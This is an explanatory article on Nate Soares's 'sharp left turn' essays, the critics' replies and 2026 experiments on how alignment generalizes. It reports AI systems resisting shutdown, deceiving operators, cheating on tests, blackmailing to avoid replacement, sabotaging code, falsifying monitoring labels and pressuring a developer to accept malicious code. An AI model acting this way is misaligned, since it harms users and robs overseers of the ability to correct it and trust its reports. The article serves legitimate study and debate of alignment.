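# Nate Soares's essays of 2022 and 2023 on the sharp left turn and on AI labs' alignment plans

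## Who Nate Soares is, and the argument of his first essay

The "sharp left turn" is a hypothesis about how the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI able to learn and act across most domains at least as well as people, could go wrong. On this hypothesis, an AI's abilities will at some point start to carry over to fields far from its training, but whatever kept it pursuing its developers' aims will not. Nate Soares introduced the name in June 2022, when he was executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that has spent years studying how to make advanced AI behave as intended. Over the next nine months he judged other researchers' plans, and then the public strategy of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, by whether they dealt with the sharp left turn.

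Soares left Google for MIRI in 2014, and the following May *MIRI's New Executive Director* (Krakovna, 2015) announced his appointment to that post. By MIRI's account, he worked mostly on strategy and research while his colleague Malo Bourgon handled much of the day-to-day running. Bourgon took over as chief executive in 2023, on a trial basis from February and officially from June, and Soares became president, a post he still holds. With Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, he wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Gioino (2026) reported in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* that Soares told a podcast he thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left.

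### The essays

Three of his pieces matter here.

- 15 June 2022: *A central AI alignment problem*, which sets out the sharp left turn. It went up on LessWrong, a web forum that hosts much of the debate about AI risk, and MIRI's blog reprinted it on 4 July.
- 12 July 2022: *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, a survey of other researchers' programmes.
- 3 March 2023: comments on "Planning for AGI and Beyond", a statement of strategy that OpenAI had published a week earlier. MIRI's blog reprinted the comments on 14 March.

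The June essay began as part of a longer draft. Rob Bensinger, a colleague at MIRI, rearranged some of the pieces, added text to connect them and posted the result while Soares was travelling. Soares wrote in a note at the top that he didn't much like it but thought it was better than nothing. MIRI (2022) included both of that summer's essays in a collection on alignment, along with about twenty other write-ups and conversations.

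### Training, generalization and alignment

A neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, is a very large set of adjustable numbers that together turn an input into an output. Developers set the numbers by gradient descent, which means they repeatedly measure how wrong the network's output is on some examples and shift every number a little in the direction that would have reduced the error. Nobody writes the procedure that results. Because training measures only outputs, two different internal procedures that give the same answers on every training example have the same error, and other factors determine which one the network learns.

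A network generalizes when it keeps working in situations unlike those in its training. Its capabilities are what it can do, regardless of its goals. It is aligned if it pursues what its developers intend ("alignment" also refers to the research that aims at this). In a new situation, an AI may simply become incompetent, which is the familiar kind of failure and often harmless. Soares's essay is about an AI that stays competent but turns out to pursue something its developers did not intend.

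### The argument

Soares starts from what he calls the acute risk period, the time in which someone could destroy the world with an AGI and nothing yet prevents it. Getting through it will take technical, political and moral work, and people are often surprised at which part he finds hardest. Aiming an AGI at anything at all looks harder to him than deciding where to aim it. (For the first AGI he recommends a simple, limited goal that ends the danger. The larger questions about what humanity values can wait.)

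As Byrnes (2025) notes in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Soares's essay elaborates one of the reasons Yudkowsky (2022) had given earlier that June, in *AGI Ruin*, for expecting AGI to cause a catastrophe. When a system in training has a false belief, its predictions go wrong and gradient descent corrects it. But gradient descent doesn't correct a wrong goal as long as the system behaves well in the cases that training covers. Yudkowsky concluded that once capabilities start to generalize far, they generalize further than alignment does.

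Soares opens his own version by forecasting that some team will eventually train an AI that generalizes well enough to master physics, bioengineering and psychology, to the point where it more or less singlehandedly threatens the world. He thinks it will probably need no specific training for its most impressive feats, just as humans reached the Moon without many generations of natural selection for rocket engineering.

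He calls this a guess, and he does little to support it. He addresses one objection, that before a small team gets so far, some larger actor such as a state will have a slightly weaker AI and will use it to stop any single system from taking control of the future. He replies that in the one real example of intelligence developing, capabilities rose sharply. Natural selection worked continuously and produced *Homo sapiens*, and with the help of machines humans now far exceed every other animal in airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity. He lists the usual rejoinders but declines to argue further. These are that natural selection is not an intelligent optimizer, that humans may not be so far above the evolutionary trend, and that culture gave humans their lead and nothing growing up inside our existing culture could beat us. All the other steps in his argument depend on this one, which rests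 on a forecast and a single historical case.

Soares argues that such a system will come to reason well because very different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. An AI that learns to play a strategy game and an AI that learns to repair software both gain from keeping track of evidence and planning ahead. Soares attributes this overlap to a simple underlying logical structure, and compares it to arithmetic, where a few laws cover every case of people pooling and dividing apples. Good capabilities therefore form what he calls an attractor well. Training that starts from many different places tends to arrive at the same general skills, much as a ball released anywhere on the slopes of a basin rolls to the same bottom. This would explain how natural selection produced general intelligence without foresight. Soares thinks a system can become formidable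 without going far down the well, since humans have gone only a short way and chimpanzees are no match for them.

The well leaves one thing open, which is what the system uses its skills for. Soares calls this a free parameter. He gives no formula, but the textbook account of rational choice shows what he means. An agent picks the action *a* for which this sum, taken over all possible outcomes *o*, is largest:

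Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

P(*o* | *a*) is the probability the agent gives to outcome *o* if it takes action *a*, and U(*o*) is how much it values that outcome. Mistakes in P make the agent perform worse at nearly every task, so training on almost anything pushes P towards the truth. U has no corresponding truth to approach, and two agents with the same excellent P and opposite U's are equally good reasoners. Developers have some influence on U because they reward some behaviour and penalize other behaviour, but they do so only in the cases they think to test, and many different U's fit those cases.

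Soares claims that no comparably strong force pulls an AI's objectives towards the ones its developers prefer. He mostly asserts this rather than arguing for it. He doesn't examine the forces that might have this effect, and critics have since proposed some.

Soares expects an AI to lose its good habits as it gets smarter, which does not follow from the argument so far. Under almost any U, an AI can do more for U while running than while switched off, so a capable planner has a reason to stay on even if nobody gave it a wish to survive. Researchers call such reasons instrumental, because they serve whatever the final goal is. They conflict with training an AI to let its operators shut it down or to keep its effects on the world small. The conflict hardly arises in a weak system, which can't look far enough ahead. In a strong system, every task has helped to strengthen the instrumental reasoning,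 and Soares expects it to override the trained reflex, much as people stop making old errors in sums once they work out arithmetic properly.

The argument gives a reason to expect a conflict, but it doesn't settle how strong the instrumental pull will be or when it will arrive. One of the first commenters on LessWrong asked why an AI should become coherent in pursuing goals, including avoiding shutdown, before or around the time it becomes superhuman at science. If excellent scientific reasoning comes well before that coherence, developers could have a very useful AI that doesn't resist them. The essay doesn't answer this question.

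### Apes, fitness and contraception

Soares relies most on the example of human evolution. Natural selection favours inclusive genetic fitness, which is success at passing on one's genes, counting those carried by relatives. Apes eat because they are hungry and have sex because it feels good, and both habits served their fitness. Someone who watched only their behaviour might have called them aligned with fitness. But apes could not have acted out of concern for it, because they can't do the abstract reasoning that connects a meal to the spread of a gene.

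Humans can calculate their fitness, but they did not start eating and mating on the basis of those calculations once they gained the ability. They invented condoms, and they would fight anyone who tried to replace their enjoyment of good food with working out their reproductive prospects by hand. Soares adds in a footnote that clever people are eager to make their beliefs more accurate, but not to rewire themselves so that they eat only in order to reproduce. In the notation above, intelligence kept improving P but left U unchanged.

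Byrnes restates the point by noting that humans invented things that had not existed while natural selection was shaping their drives, such as ice cream, video games and hormonal birth control. Their way of finding things out kept working, because it works in any orderly world, but a taste for sweet food and for sex stopped being a reliable guide to fitness.

The human case shows that an optimization process can produce a capable mind that doesn't care about what the process optimized for. Soares mostly assumes that gradient descent is enough like natural selection to make the same outcome likely in an AI, which has been much disputed since.

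### The strawberry problem

Soares names two challenges that follow directly from the sharp left turn. One is directing a capable AGI towards an objective its developers choose, and the other is making it corrigible, meaning that it lets its operators correct it or shut it down. The strawberry problem, a puzzle Yudkowsky had long used, combines both in one task: get an AI to place two strawberries on a plate that are identical at the cellular level, though not the molecular level, and then do nothing else.

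Copying a strawberry cell by cell takes very advanced bioengineering, so only a highly capable AI could do it. If the AI uses its skills for this when it could have used them for anything else, its developers know how to direct it. If it then stops, either it is corrigible or, Soares allows, it has learned a subtle human sense of what counts as doing nothing. Stopping is hard because an AI that valued only the two strawberries would have a reason to go on guarding the plate, and to keep away anyone who might switch it off before it was sure of the result. The task also raises no moral questions, so it tests the ability to aim an AGI separately from the choice of where to aim it.

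### OpenMind

Soares invents a lab, OpenMind, to show how developers could wrongly believe they had met both challenges. The team trains its AIs in lots of video games and simulated environments, and has good luck getting them to pursue objectives that operators describe in English. To get the AIs to accept shutdown, the developers mark certain characters in the games as operators and train the AIs to let those characters remove them from play. To keep their impact low, they train them not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft. They also give the AIs moral dilemmas, such as whether to poison the operator's opponent in a given circumstance, and find that they learn to answer these as well as anything else. The team concludes that alignment was easy and can't see what the people at MIRI were worried about.

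Then the system goes through the sharp left turn, and its skills improve quickly in settings unlike any it trained in. Soares follows two of OpenMind's corrections through the change. The developers had trained the AI out of convincing itself that bad situations are unlikely. This correction holds because it taught accurate belief, which the attractor well supports. They had also trained the AI to accept shutdown, but this correction fails. The AI begins to want to avoid shutdown, and to deceive its operators when deception is useful. Before the turn, nobody at OpenMind had reason to distinguish the two corrections, because in each case the team had seen an unwanted behaviour, trained against it and watched it go away.

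The story is not evidence, since the AI fails because Soares wrote it that way. But he also predicts that real AIs will score better and better on measures of alignment before the turn, and that this will create a false sense of security. He therefore finds little comfort in language models that handle moral dilemmas as well as they handle other questions. Chimpanzees, he points out, learn from human cues more easily than squirrels do, but this is no reason to think that a chimpanzee with enhanced intelligence would be more willing than an enhanced squirrel to give up its hunger drive and eat purely for the sake of fitness. Readers may object that nothing could refute a theory that discounts good news in advance. Soares admits that this is inconvenient and names a few things that would change his mind.

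### What Soares does not claim

In the June essay, Soares treats recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly uses gains in its intelligence to make itself smarter still, as one possible but unnecessary route to the sharp left turn. Humans outstripped the other animals without understanding or controlling their own minds well enough to improve them recursively. He has in mind an AI gaining whatever humans have and chimpanzees lack, an intelligence general enough to be dangerous. Three days earlier he had published *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, a reply to critics who thought MIRI had spent too much time on the subject.

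Soares does not think alignment is extraordinarily hard as a technical problem, and he calls that account of his views "flatly false". He compares the task to mastering any other scientific field. It is perhaps somewhat harder because intelligence is more complicated than physics, or perhaps somewhat easier because people have more introspective access to a working mind than to the low-level workings of matter. The situation is worse than usual in that researchers probably have to master general intelligence before they have spent long working with examples of it. He expects people to kill themselves by accident within a few years of having AGIs, unless someone takes a decisive step to prevent it. This alone would not have undermined his hope, but his impression that almost nobody was working on the hard parts did. Bensinger (2022), in MIRI's *July 2022 newsletter*, accordingly presented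 the essay as a call for far more effort on this one problem.

Soares sets a low bar for success. He thinks it is silly to seek provable guarantees and, following Yudkowsky, would call an AGI safe if it had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. His reason for doing the work is that he thinks the risk of extinction is very large. He rejects the argument that the stakes are so high that even a tiny risk would justify it.

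Some readers took away only the slogan about capabilities and alignment. According to a later review, *Sharp Left Turn*, people in the field who had read the essay kept missing the part about specific dynamics that break an AI's alignment as its capabilities generalize. The essay covers these dynamics in its passages on the well, the free parameter and the incentive to survive. But Soares describes the essay as a summary of his position, not a defence of it, and accepts that he would have to go much further into the counterarguments to convince a sceptic. He mentions one counterargument, that people, unlike natural selection, can foresee the difficulty and adjust their training methods to meet it. He agrees that this gives them a better chance, but he only explained why he still found the current proposals unpromising in the essay of 12 July.

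## Objections to the sharp left turn, and the evidence so far

Soares's essay runs several predictions together, and a critic can accept some and reject others. In August 2022 Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI lab, separated out three claims:

- Capabilities generalize far, so that an AI does well in many fields for which nobody trained it. Two optional additions make this more alarming: the abilities spread to every field at once, and they do so in a sudden jump.
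- Alignment methods that used to work stop working during this change.
- Humans fail to intervene, because they don't notice in time or because they notice and can't find a fix.

Krakovna later compared this with a more widely shared account of how AI could cause a catastrophe. That account also assumes that capabilities generalize far and that humans fail to intervene. It doesn't assume the jump or the simultaneous spread, and it relies on only a weak version of the claim about alignment methods, for example that tools for reading a network's internals miss deceptive reasoning in more powerful systems. So showing that the turn won't be sharp removes less of the danger than it may seem. Sharpness was still the main subject of the dispute in 2023, and the central question was whether human evolution is any guide to it.

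### Culture and the human leap

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) argues that humans leapt ahead for a reason that doesn't apply to AI. Most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies, because only its genes pass to the next generation. Humans began to pass on knowledge through culture as well. Pope supposes that a brain makes two updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a twenty-year generation, while the genome gets one. Even if only a ten-thousandth of what people learn outlives them, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genes do. On Pope's account, the leap came from starting to keep learning that had nearly all been lost before, and that change could happen only once.

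Pope thinks AI developers waste nothing comparable, because they put most of their computing power into one long training run of a single large network. To reproduce what happened in evolution, they would have to build a second learner inside the first, train it on a signal that ignored human aims, give it about a billion times more computing power than the outer process, and leave it unsupervised. He thinks no sane developer would do this, even one who cared only about capabilities.

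Pope thinks progress could become very fast in two ways. AIs could speed up AI research, or they could gather new data that teach them new skills. He expects either to produce smaller jumps than culture gave humans, and he expects alignment methods to keep working through them. To support this, he lists eight alignment methods and eleven recent advances in capabilities, and predicts that no method would fail catastrophically when combined with any of the advances. He makes an exception for methods that depend on a network's internal structure. He urges researchers to test this prediction.

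Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, replied that Pope's two remaining routes look very much like culture. If AIs could do research as well as people, at machine speed and in many copies, progress might accelerate by orders of magnitude, and Pope doesn't explain why it wouldn't. Mowshowitz also objected to the word "no" in Pope's title. If humans had advanced slowly and steadily, and had consciously pursued their genetic fitness, people would have found that reassuring, so the actual history must be some evidence. He is right, but his argument doesn't show how strong that evidence is.

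Kulveit (2023), in *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, disputes the biology, arguing that animals already pass on a good deal of what they learn. Young animals imitate their parents, and beavers leave dams to their descendants. In monkeys, about a tenth of the neurons in two regions of the cortex fire both when the animal acts and when it watches another perform the same action, which seems more than enough for copying a parent. If other animals had the capacity and the gain was so large, it is odd that no other species achieved it.

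Kulveit offers an alternative in which culture was a new search process, running on many brains at once, that happened to find fire, symbolic language and trade. He imagines a world where an ancestor who repeats a specific 128-bit string casts a spell that raises fitness by 50%. Such an ancestor might have had plenty of capacity to transmit knowledge and lacked only the string, so finding it would produce a sudden jump. Nobody knows whether the real history resembled this. Kulveit is sceptical of strong conclusions from evolution in either direction. But Pope's argument assumes that we understand the human leap well enough to set it aside, and Kulveit's objection to that assumption seems sound.

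### Learning outside gradient descent

Kulveit also doubts that AI training wastes so little. A user could explain something new to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, but it would retain none of it in a new conversation, much as most of what an animal learns in Pope's account is lost when it dies. Krakovna and her colleagues had already suggested that capabilities might generalize far once an AI learns outside the training process, perhaps by writing notes to itself or by finding a faster way to learn than gradient descent.

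Byrnes makes this the centre of his 2025 review. Open-ended progress, he argues, takes three ingredients: generating and sharing ideas, selecting the good ones, and building new ideas on those that survive. Pope discusses the sharing of ideas at length and leaves out the rest. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will learn more mathematics without any new data, because they can tell which ideas are coherent. Game-playing AIs also improve by themselves, but only because the rules of a game like chess determine the result exactly, and military strategy and economics have no equivalent test.

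Humans have gone from stone tools to nuclear weapons in 100,000 years with much the same brains. Language models, by contrast, improved because people kept giving them more data and better training. Byrnes judged in 2025 that public models did not yet significantly combine his three ingredients, since they didn't permanently learn what they worked out in a conversation. He uses "sharp left turn" to mean the arrival of AIs that do combine them. He expects this to take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years.

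Much depends on whether future gains come from gradient descent or from an AI that keeps learning on its own. With gradient descent, developers choose each new round of training and can test the result before they release it. An AI that keeps learning on its own will come across options that no developer considered and that its training did not address. Pope's list of compatible methods covers only gains from gradient descent.

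Even an AI of this kind needn't resist its operators. Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, asked Soares in a comment why coherent pursuit of goals should arrive as early as superhuman science. He granted that the two might share a deep structure, but compared them to matter and energy. Although matter and energy are equivalent, someone who predicted before the industrial revolution that abundant energy would soon bring abundant matter would have been badly wrong, because it takes an enormous amount of energy to make a little matter. Similarly, a great deal of scientific skill might bring only a little goal-directedness.

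Ngo's question remains one of the best objections to the essay. The nearest thing to an answer is a position Soares took in a 2023 discussion with Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. As Byrnes summarizes it, original research requires an AI to think about its own thinking, which leads it to reconsider what it wants. Byrnes isn't sure he agrees, and would want to know how the AI got its abilities before deciding.

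### Ev, and whether humans abandoned fitness

Byrnes agrees with Pope that natural selection is a poor model of AI training, and offers a story in its place. A demigod called Ev designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to have high genetic fitness. She gives them a powerful learning algorithm and innate drives, such as an aversion to pain and a liking for sweet food. She tests them in Africa, adjusts the design until it works, and leaves. When she returns in 2025, she finds people taking Ozempic to suppress the hunger she designed, and exploring video games indoors out of the curiosity she meant them to use on the landscape.

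Ev corresponds to the programmers, who also write a learning algorithm and choose what to reward, so Pope's complaint that evolution is wasteful doesn't apply to her. She could not make fitness an explicit goal, and the drives she used instead promoted it less well as humans transformed their surroundings. Byrnes concedes that developers can watch their AIs and intervene as they run, which Ev did not do. This difference is large as long as people can follow what the AI is doing.

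Some critics deny that humans abandoned fitness. Jacob Cannell argues that evolution solved its alignment problem, and Katja Grace, another AI researcher, argues similarly. In the comments under Kulveit's reply, a defender of this view notes that there are about 8 billion humans and only 100,000 to 300,000 chimpanzees. Others answer that some insects far outnumber humans, and that birth rates in industrialized countries have fallen below replacement. Kaj Sotala questions the whole comparison. He argues that biologists usually measure a gene's fitness relative to its rivals, so it isn't clear that evolution was optimizing a species for anything.

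Much of this dispute arises because Cannell is talking about results while Soares is talking about motives. Humans can be numerous without caring about the spread of their genes, and Soares worries that the results will stop being good once such creatures have enough power to get what they do care about. Byrnes thinks there is no answer to whether Ev should be pleased, since she is fictional and we can give her any purpose we like. He concludes from the story that she would be surprised.

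### The opposite thesis

Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, argues the reverse of Soares's central claim. Many developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model learns to predict how people would rate an answer and the main model learns to produce answers that score well. Millidge points out that the reward model is often a small component on top of the main network, and works well without much effort. He infers that judging outcomes is easier than bringing them about, just as checking a proof is easier than finding one and young children know what they want long before they can get it.

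He adds that human writing is full of discussion of values, so a language model picks them up with almost no extra training. He also argues that an AI can handle uncertainty about whether an outcome is good by assuming that it's bad, but that caution alone won't help it when it is unsure how to build something.

One objection is that people can give an AI preferences about things that nobody can do yet. Byrnes illustrates this with a super-plague, which he firmly opposes although he has no idea how to make one. He replies that the objection assumes the AI is robustly motivated to be helpful or obedient, when the dispute is about whether that motivation survives as the AI acquires new concepts and options. Millidge shows that a capable AI will probably understand what people value. Soares never denied this, and the humans in his analogy with evolution understand genetic fitness perfectly well.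 Millidge admits that he doesn't fully understand how to instil values in such a system, and that a strong model can find inputs that fool its reward model if it optimizes against that reward model without restraint.

### The 2025 book and Carlsmith's critique

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, restates the argument in terms of alien drives. In the summary by Carlsmith, a philosopher who was about to join the AI company Anthropic, current methods produce AIs with a tangle of strange, inhuman drives that happen to lead to highly rewarded behaviour in training, but lead to catastrophe in a more powerful AI or in unfamiliar circumstances. This version still relies on a gap between behaviour in training and later behaviour, but it doesn't require a sudden jump in capabilities.

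Carlsmith finds a disanalogy with evolution that helps Millidge's side. Natural selection could not have pointed human motives at genetic fitness, because humans had no such concept until recently. Language models learn what "honesty" and "harmlessness" mean at a very early stage, before developers shape their behaviour, so those concepts have a better chance of becoming part of what moves them. (He grants that an AI can know what a word means and not care.)

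His main objection would hold even if the drives were alien. Slightly wrong values are disastrous in an AI that optimizes the whole future, but he doesn't think anyone should build one. He wants AIs that follow instructions and refuse to go rogue, much as a decent person rules out certain acts without first working out the consequences. Such refusals can tolerate error, just as image classifiers are reliable enough for many uses despite making mistakes no human would make. The refusals only have to hold up on the dangerous opportunities the AI actually encounters.

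Carlsmith's reply to Soares is the most promising, but it relies on the kind of trained restraint that the June essay expects a capable planner to override. He acknowledges that an AI with some long-term goals might look for the nearest harmful plan its scruples don't forbid, and that alien motives make its behaviour harder to predict. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on such restraint in AIs smarter than humans.

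### What could count against Soares

In a footnote to the June essay, Soares answered the charge that nothing could refute him. He had discounted good answers to moral questions in advance, partly so that he could refer people back to the essay when they asked him to update on them. He wrote that a technical understanding of intelligence could undermine his view, as could seeing AIs pass certain thresholds of capability without a sharp left turn. He didn't specify the thresholds but hoped to recognize them when he saw them. A full superintelligence without a turn would also convince him, but that evidence would come too late to be useful.

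The sharp left turn claim is falsifiable, but very little of it can be tested beforehand. Soares and his opponents both expect AIs to behave better and better for now, so good behaviour is weak evidence for either side. For the same reason, bad behaviour in current models is weak evidence for Soares's view. Carlsmith complains that people worried about alignment often count misbehaviour as evidence but not good behaviour. He says anyone who learns from the bad cases should learn from the good ones too.

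Mathematics is an obvious place to look for a threshold. When Byrnes wrote his review, he could still say that no AI had proved a long-standing conjecture on its own. In August 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model, Astra, solved ten major open problems (*OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). This didn't lead to anything like the loss of control that Soares described. But his turn involves mastery of fields such as bioengineering and psychology, which let an AI reshape the world, and mathematics is unusual in that a computer can check the answers. Soares doesn't seem to have said whether solving such problems was one of his thresholds. The result still bears on Ngo's question, because it shows that an AI can reach very high research ability in at least one science without an evident bid for power.

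### Experiments on how alignment generalizes

Researchers can also test how far good behaviour carries over from training to unfamiliar settings, though only in systems that haven't gone through a turn. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, reports a mostly negative result. Midtraining comes between a model's initial training on text and its later training on tasks. OpenAI trained one copy of a model the size of its o4-mini on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens, which are words or pieces of words) depicting AIs that behave well when tempted. A second copy got the same quantity about AIs that behave badly, and a third got neither. All three then had the same training in reasoning, mathematics and coding, with no safety training.

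On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies ranked in the expected order. In more varied chat tests, the copies given either set of documents scored as well as or better than the copy given neither, and the stories about bad AIs helped about as much as the stories about good ones. In agentic tests, where a model takes actions over several steps, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly. These tests included coding problems that could not be solved without cheating. The three copies had about equal general capabilities.

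The effect faded with distance from the training material, as Soares would expect. But the intervention was weak, and OpenAI had left out the safety training that normally follows. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cites a more worrying case, in which standard training on human feedback made a misaligned model behave well in chat but not when it acted as an agent.

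Two other experiments went better. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents that explain a developer's rules and the reasons for them, then on simple conversations. They tested each model as a company's email agent that discovers it might be replaced and has the chance to do harm to prevent this. The rate of harmful behaviour fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Training on conversations that included written reasoning, without the documents, reduced the rates only to 48% and 14%. With more conversation data, though, this simpler method did as well in one of the models.

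Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded an OpenAI model for traits such as honesty and openness to correction. It did better on 44 of 53 benchmarks than a model given the same amount of training without these rewards. When they rewarded good behaviour only in conversations about health, the model also cheated and deceived less in other fields. This counts against the idea that alignment training affects behaviour only in the cases it covers. The study doesn't test whether the traits survive a large gain in capabilities, because the two models were about equally capable.

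Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, argues from the record of several model generations that alignment increasingly looks solvable. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026) he recalls getting nervous early in 2025, when heavy reinforcement learning was producing models that lied and cheated on tests. Anthropic measures alignment by having one AI try to provoke another into misbehaving while a third judges the result. On this measure its models improved markedly between May and November 2025, even as their training intensified. A modest amount of extra training data reduced blackmail and similar behaviour in its tests to essentially zero. Leike adds a caveat close to Soares's argument, which is that people can still read and understand what these models do, and that aligning models whose actions they can't understand remains unsolved.

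Later findings complicate the record even on current models. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, July 2026) described frontier models from several developers sabotaging code, assisting fraud and falsifying labels meant for monitoring other AIs. Anthropic examined incidents in which Claude had taken harmful actions during cybersecurity work, and re-created one of them as a simulation for two newer models. Both misbehaved substantially less often than the model in the original incident, but still at what the company called "concerning rates". In August, Semafor reported a finding by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. During a hacking test, a Claude Mythos model wrote malicious code, set up fake accounts to press a human developer to accept it, and then passed it off as an innocent mistake.

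These failures show that training that removes one kind of misconduct can leave others in place, and the deception of a real person is worse than anything in the simulated blackmail tests. They don't show alignment failing as capabilities leap. The testers had asked the Mythos model to attack, and it lied to carry out that task. In the cases Carlsmith reviewed earlier, AIs that resisted or deceived people were also mostly pursuing goals that humans could recognize. Soares, by contrast, predicts an AI that uses its abilities for an end nobody gave it, and none of the 2026 findings described here is a clear case of that.

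## The survey of research plans, and the researchers' answers

In his July 2022 essay, Soares went through about a dozen research plans and asked whether each one, if it achieved its own goals, would help keep an AI aligned through a sharp left turn. He didn't think passing this test was enough to make a plan work. Most of the essay consists of imagined dialogues in which an invented version of a named researcher proposes a plan and Soares replies. He called everyone whose plan he discussed commendable for trying.

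Soares warned that he was probably misunderstanding some plans and reducing others to stupider versions. He had shown a few dialogues to the people in them, but this delayed publication, so most had no chance to check their part. One reader commented that they would have been embarrassed to publish criticism of imaginary paraphrases, because a critic who quotes can at least reason carefully about the words, even with a wrong picture of their author. Another reader answered that checking every part with so many people would have taken too much effort, and that commenters could correct any mistakes. People behind at least four of the plans did comment that he had misdescribed their work or its purpose.

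In his footnotes, Soares counts nine or more approaches that assume the problem away or try to avoid facing it. About three, all supported by MIRI, address part of it. One more, or perhaps two, might help if they did far better than he expected, and another two might add a little safety to someone else's solution. He was slightly surprised by how many approaches were promising, but he thought most of the field's working hours went to other work.

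### Plans that Soares thinks assume the problem away

Soares attributes to Owen Cotton-Barratt, co-author of a paper on truthful AI, the idea of training AGIs to be truthful, so that people can ask them early on whether they are plotting to deceive anyone. Soares asks how developers would make an AGI truthful and what would keep it truthful after the sharp left turn. He compares this with a simpler goal, an AGI that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Such an AGI wouldn't have to accept correction, and diamond can be defined as carbon atoms in a particular lattice. Defining truth involves the operators' state of mind and hard questions about which ways of phrasing things count as manipulation. Soares thinks nobody has any idea how to build even the diamond maximizer, so a plan that starts with a truthful AGI assumes that a harder problem has already been solved.

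Cotton-Barratt, replying under Soares's essay, liked the June argument but denied that he had missed the point, saying that truthful AI was never meant to solve the hard part of alignment. He hoped it would leave society better placed to tackle such problems and would draw in talented people who weren't thinking about alignment. He added that he couldn't yet see the hard part clearly, and that attacking it too early might produce work he would later find irrelevant. The main author of the paper's alignment appendix likewise replied that the appendix says work on truthfulness is likely to meet many of the same difficulties as alignment. So Soares and the researchers hardly disagreed about what truthful AI can do, and he was criticizing a plan they didn't hold.

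Some commenters doubted the diamond claim. One observed that human behaviour has carried over rather well from the conditions in which humans evolved, since people still tell stories, make friends and eat food. Evolution's criterion didn't carry over, but AI developers choose the training situations as well as the criterion. Another commenter sketched a training programme for a diamond maximizer, with puzzles meant to teach it physics before it learned to modify itself. Partway through, this commenter realized that the most important gains might come from a process inside the AI that the training didn't control, and did not yet have an answer.

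Soares makes the same point against Vivek Hebbar, who had raised with him in conversation an idealized case in which developers have a perfect measure of how good each outcome is. Every step of gradient descent would then teach the AI something about how to act and something about what to value, so the developers could keep training until the AI was both capable and aligned. Soares replies that this assumes all of the AI's abilities come from training, whereas he expects many to come from elsewhere, as many human abilities came from culture.

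Evan Hubinger, then a colleague at MIRI, had suggested in another conversation that current methods make it hard to separate an AI's values from its capabilities, so researchers could look for a training regime that makes an AI both capable and aligned, and publish it. Hardly anyone, he reasoned, would misalign an AI on purpose. Soares objects that the regime would have to preserve alignment through the sharp left turn, which is the original problem, and that everyone would then have to adopt it. He also doubts that values and capabilities will stay hard to separate. The truthfulness appendix's author thought Hubinger's remark was about getting a solution adopted once someone had found it, and that Hubinger's published proposals were a better target for criticism.

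Soares writes one dialogue with a character he calls a "fairly straw version" of Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind. The character thinks Soares is overconfident, and plans to train the AI with some awareness of the risks and hope for the best. Both men replied, and Shah summarized his own plan as giving overseers as much power as possible to detect problems in what an AI does and how it reasons. He agreed that this wouldn't help much in a sharp left turn, but he thinks the turn is unlikely and was trying to solve the problem in the cases he does expect. Shah also thinks stronger oversight could affect which form high capability takes, if it can take more than the one that Soares's attractor well implies.

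Ngo was closer to Soares. He put the chance that Soares's view is right at perhaps 20%, and had recently written a similar list of research directions that he expected to fail if the problem turned out to be hard. But he objected to Soares's confidence. Soares had said he could already see why the usual clever ideas would fail, and Ngo answered that the ideas that make a problem easy are generally ones nobody has considered yet. He realized this made his own position sound unfalsifiable. He didn't think his argument was a reason to relax, and wanted more people to work on the hard cases.

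Shah's reply shows how much the survey depends on the forecast in the June essay. Ignoring the sharp left turn is a flaw in a plan only if the turn is reasonably likely. If its probability is 20%, Soares still has a strong complaint that so few people work on it, but not a reason to drop the other plans.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI to report things it may know that its overseers can't see. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), Paul Christiano's research group, was working on it. Rewarding correct answers is not enough. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains that an AI could learn either to tell the truth or to say whatever its questioner would believe. Both policies give the same answers wherever the questioner is right, so training on correct answers doesn't favor either one. According to *How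 is ARC planning to use ELK*, ordinary training on human feedback is sufficient when overseers know everything the AI knows. ELK is for cases where people need the AI's knowledge to judge the consequences of an action.

Soares attributed his account of the plan to Ryan Greenblatt, because Christiano had been on vacation the last time Soares tried to understand it. In this account, developers train a second system alongside the AGI, the "ELK head", which reads out what the AGI knows and raises an alarm when the AGI starts to consider deception. A third system uses this information to bring out the bad behaviour so that gradient descent can correct it. The hope is that if gradient descent can create an intelligent mind, it can also create a decoder for that mind.

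Soares then supposes that the AGI goes through a sharp left turn. Flaws in its alignment that it had never noticed now start to matter, and the developers have to remove them. He first objects that the new abilities might not have come from gradient descent, in which case exposing the bad behaviour to gradient descent may not fix it, at least not easily or quickly.

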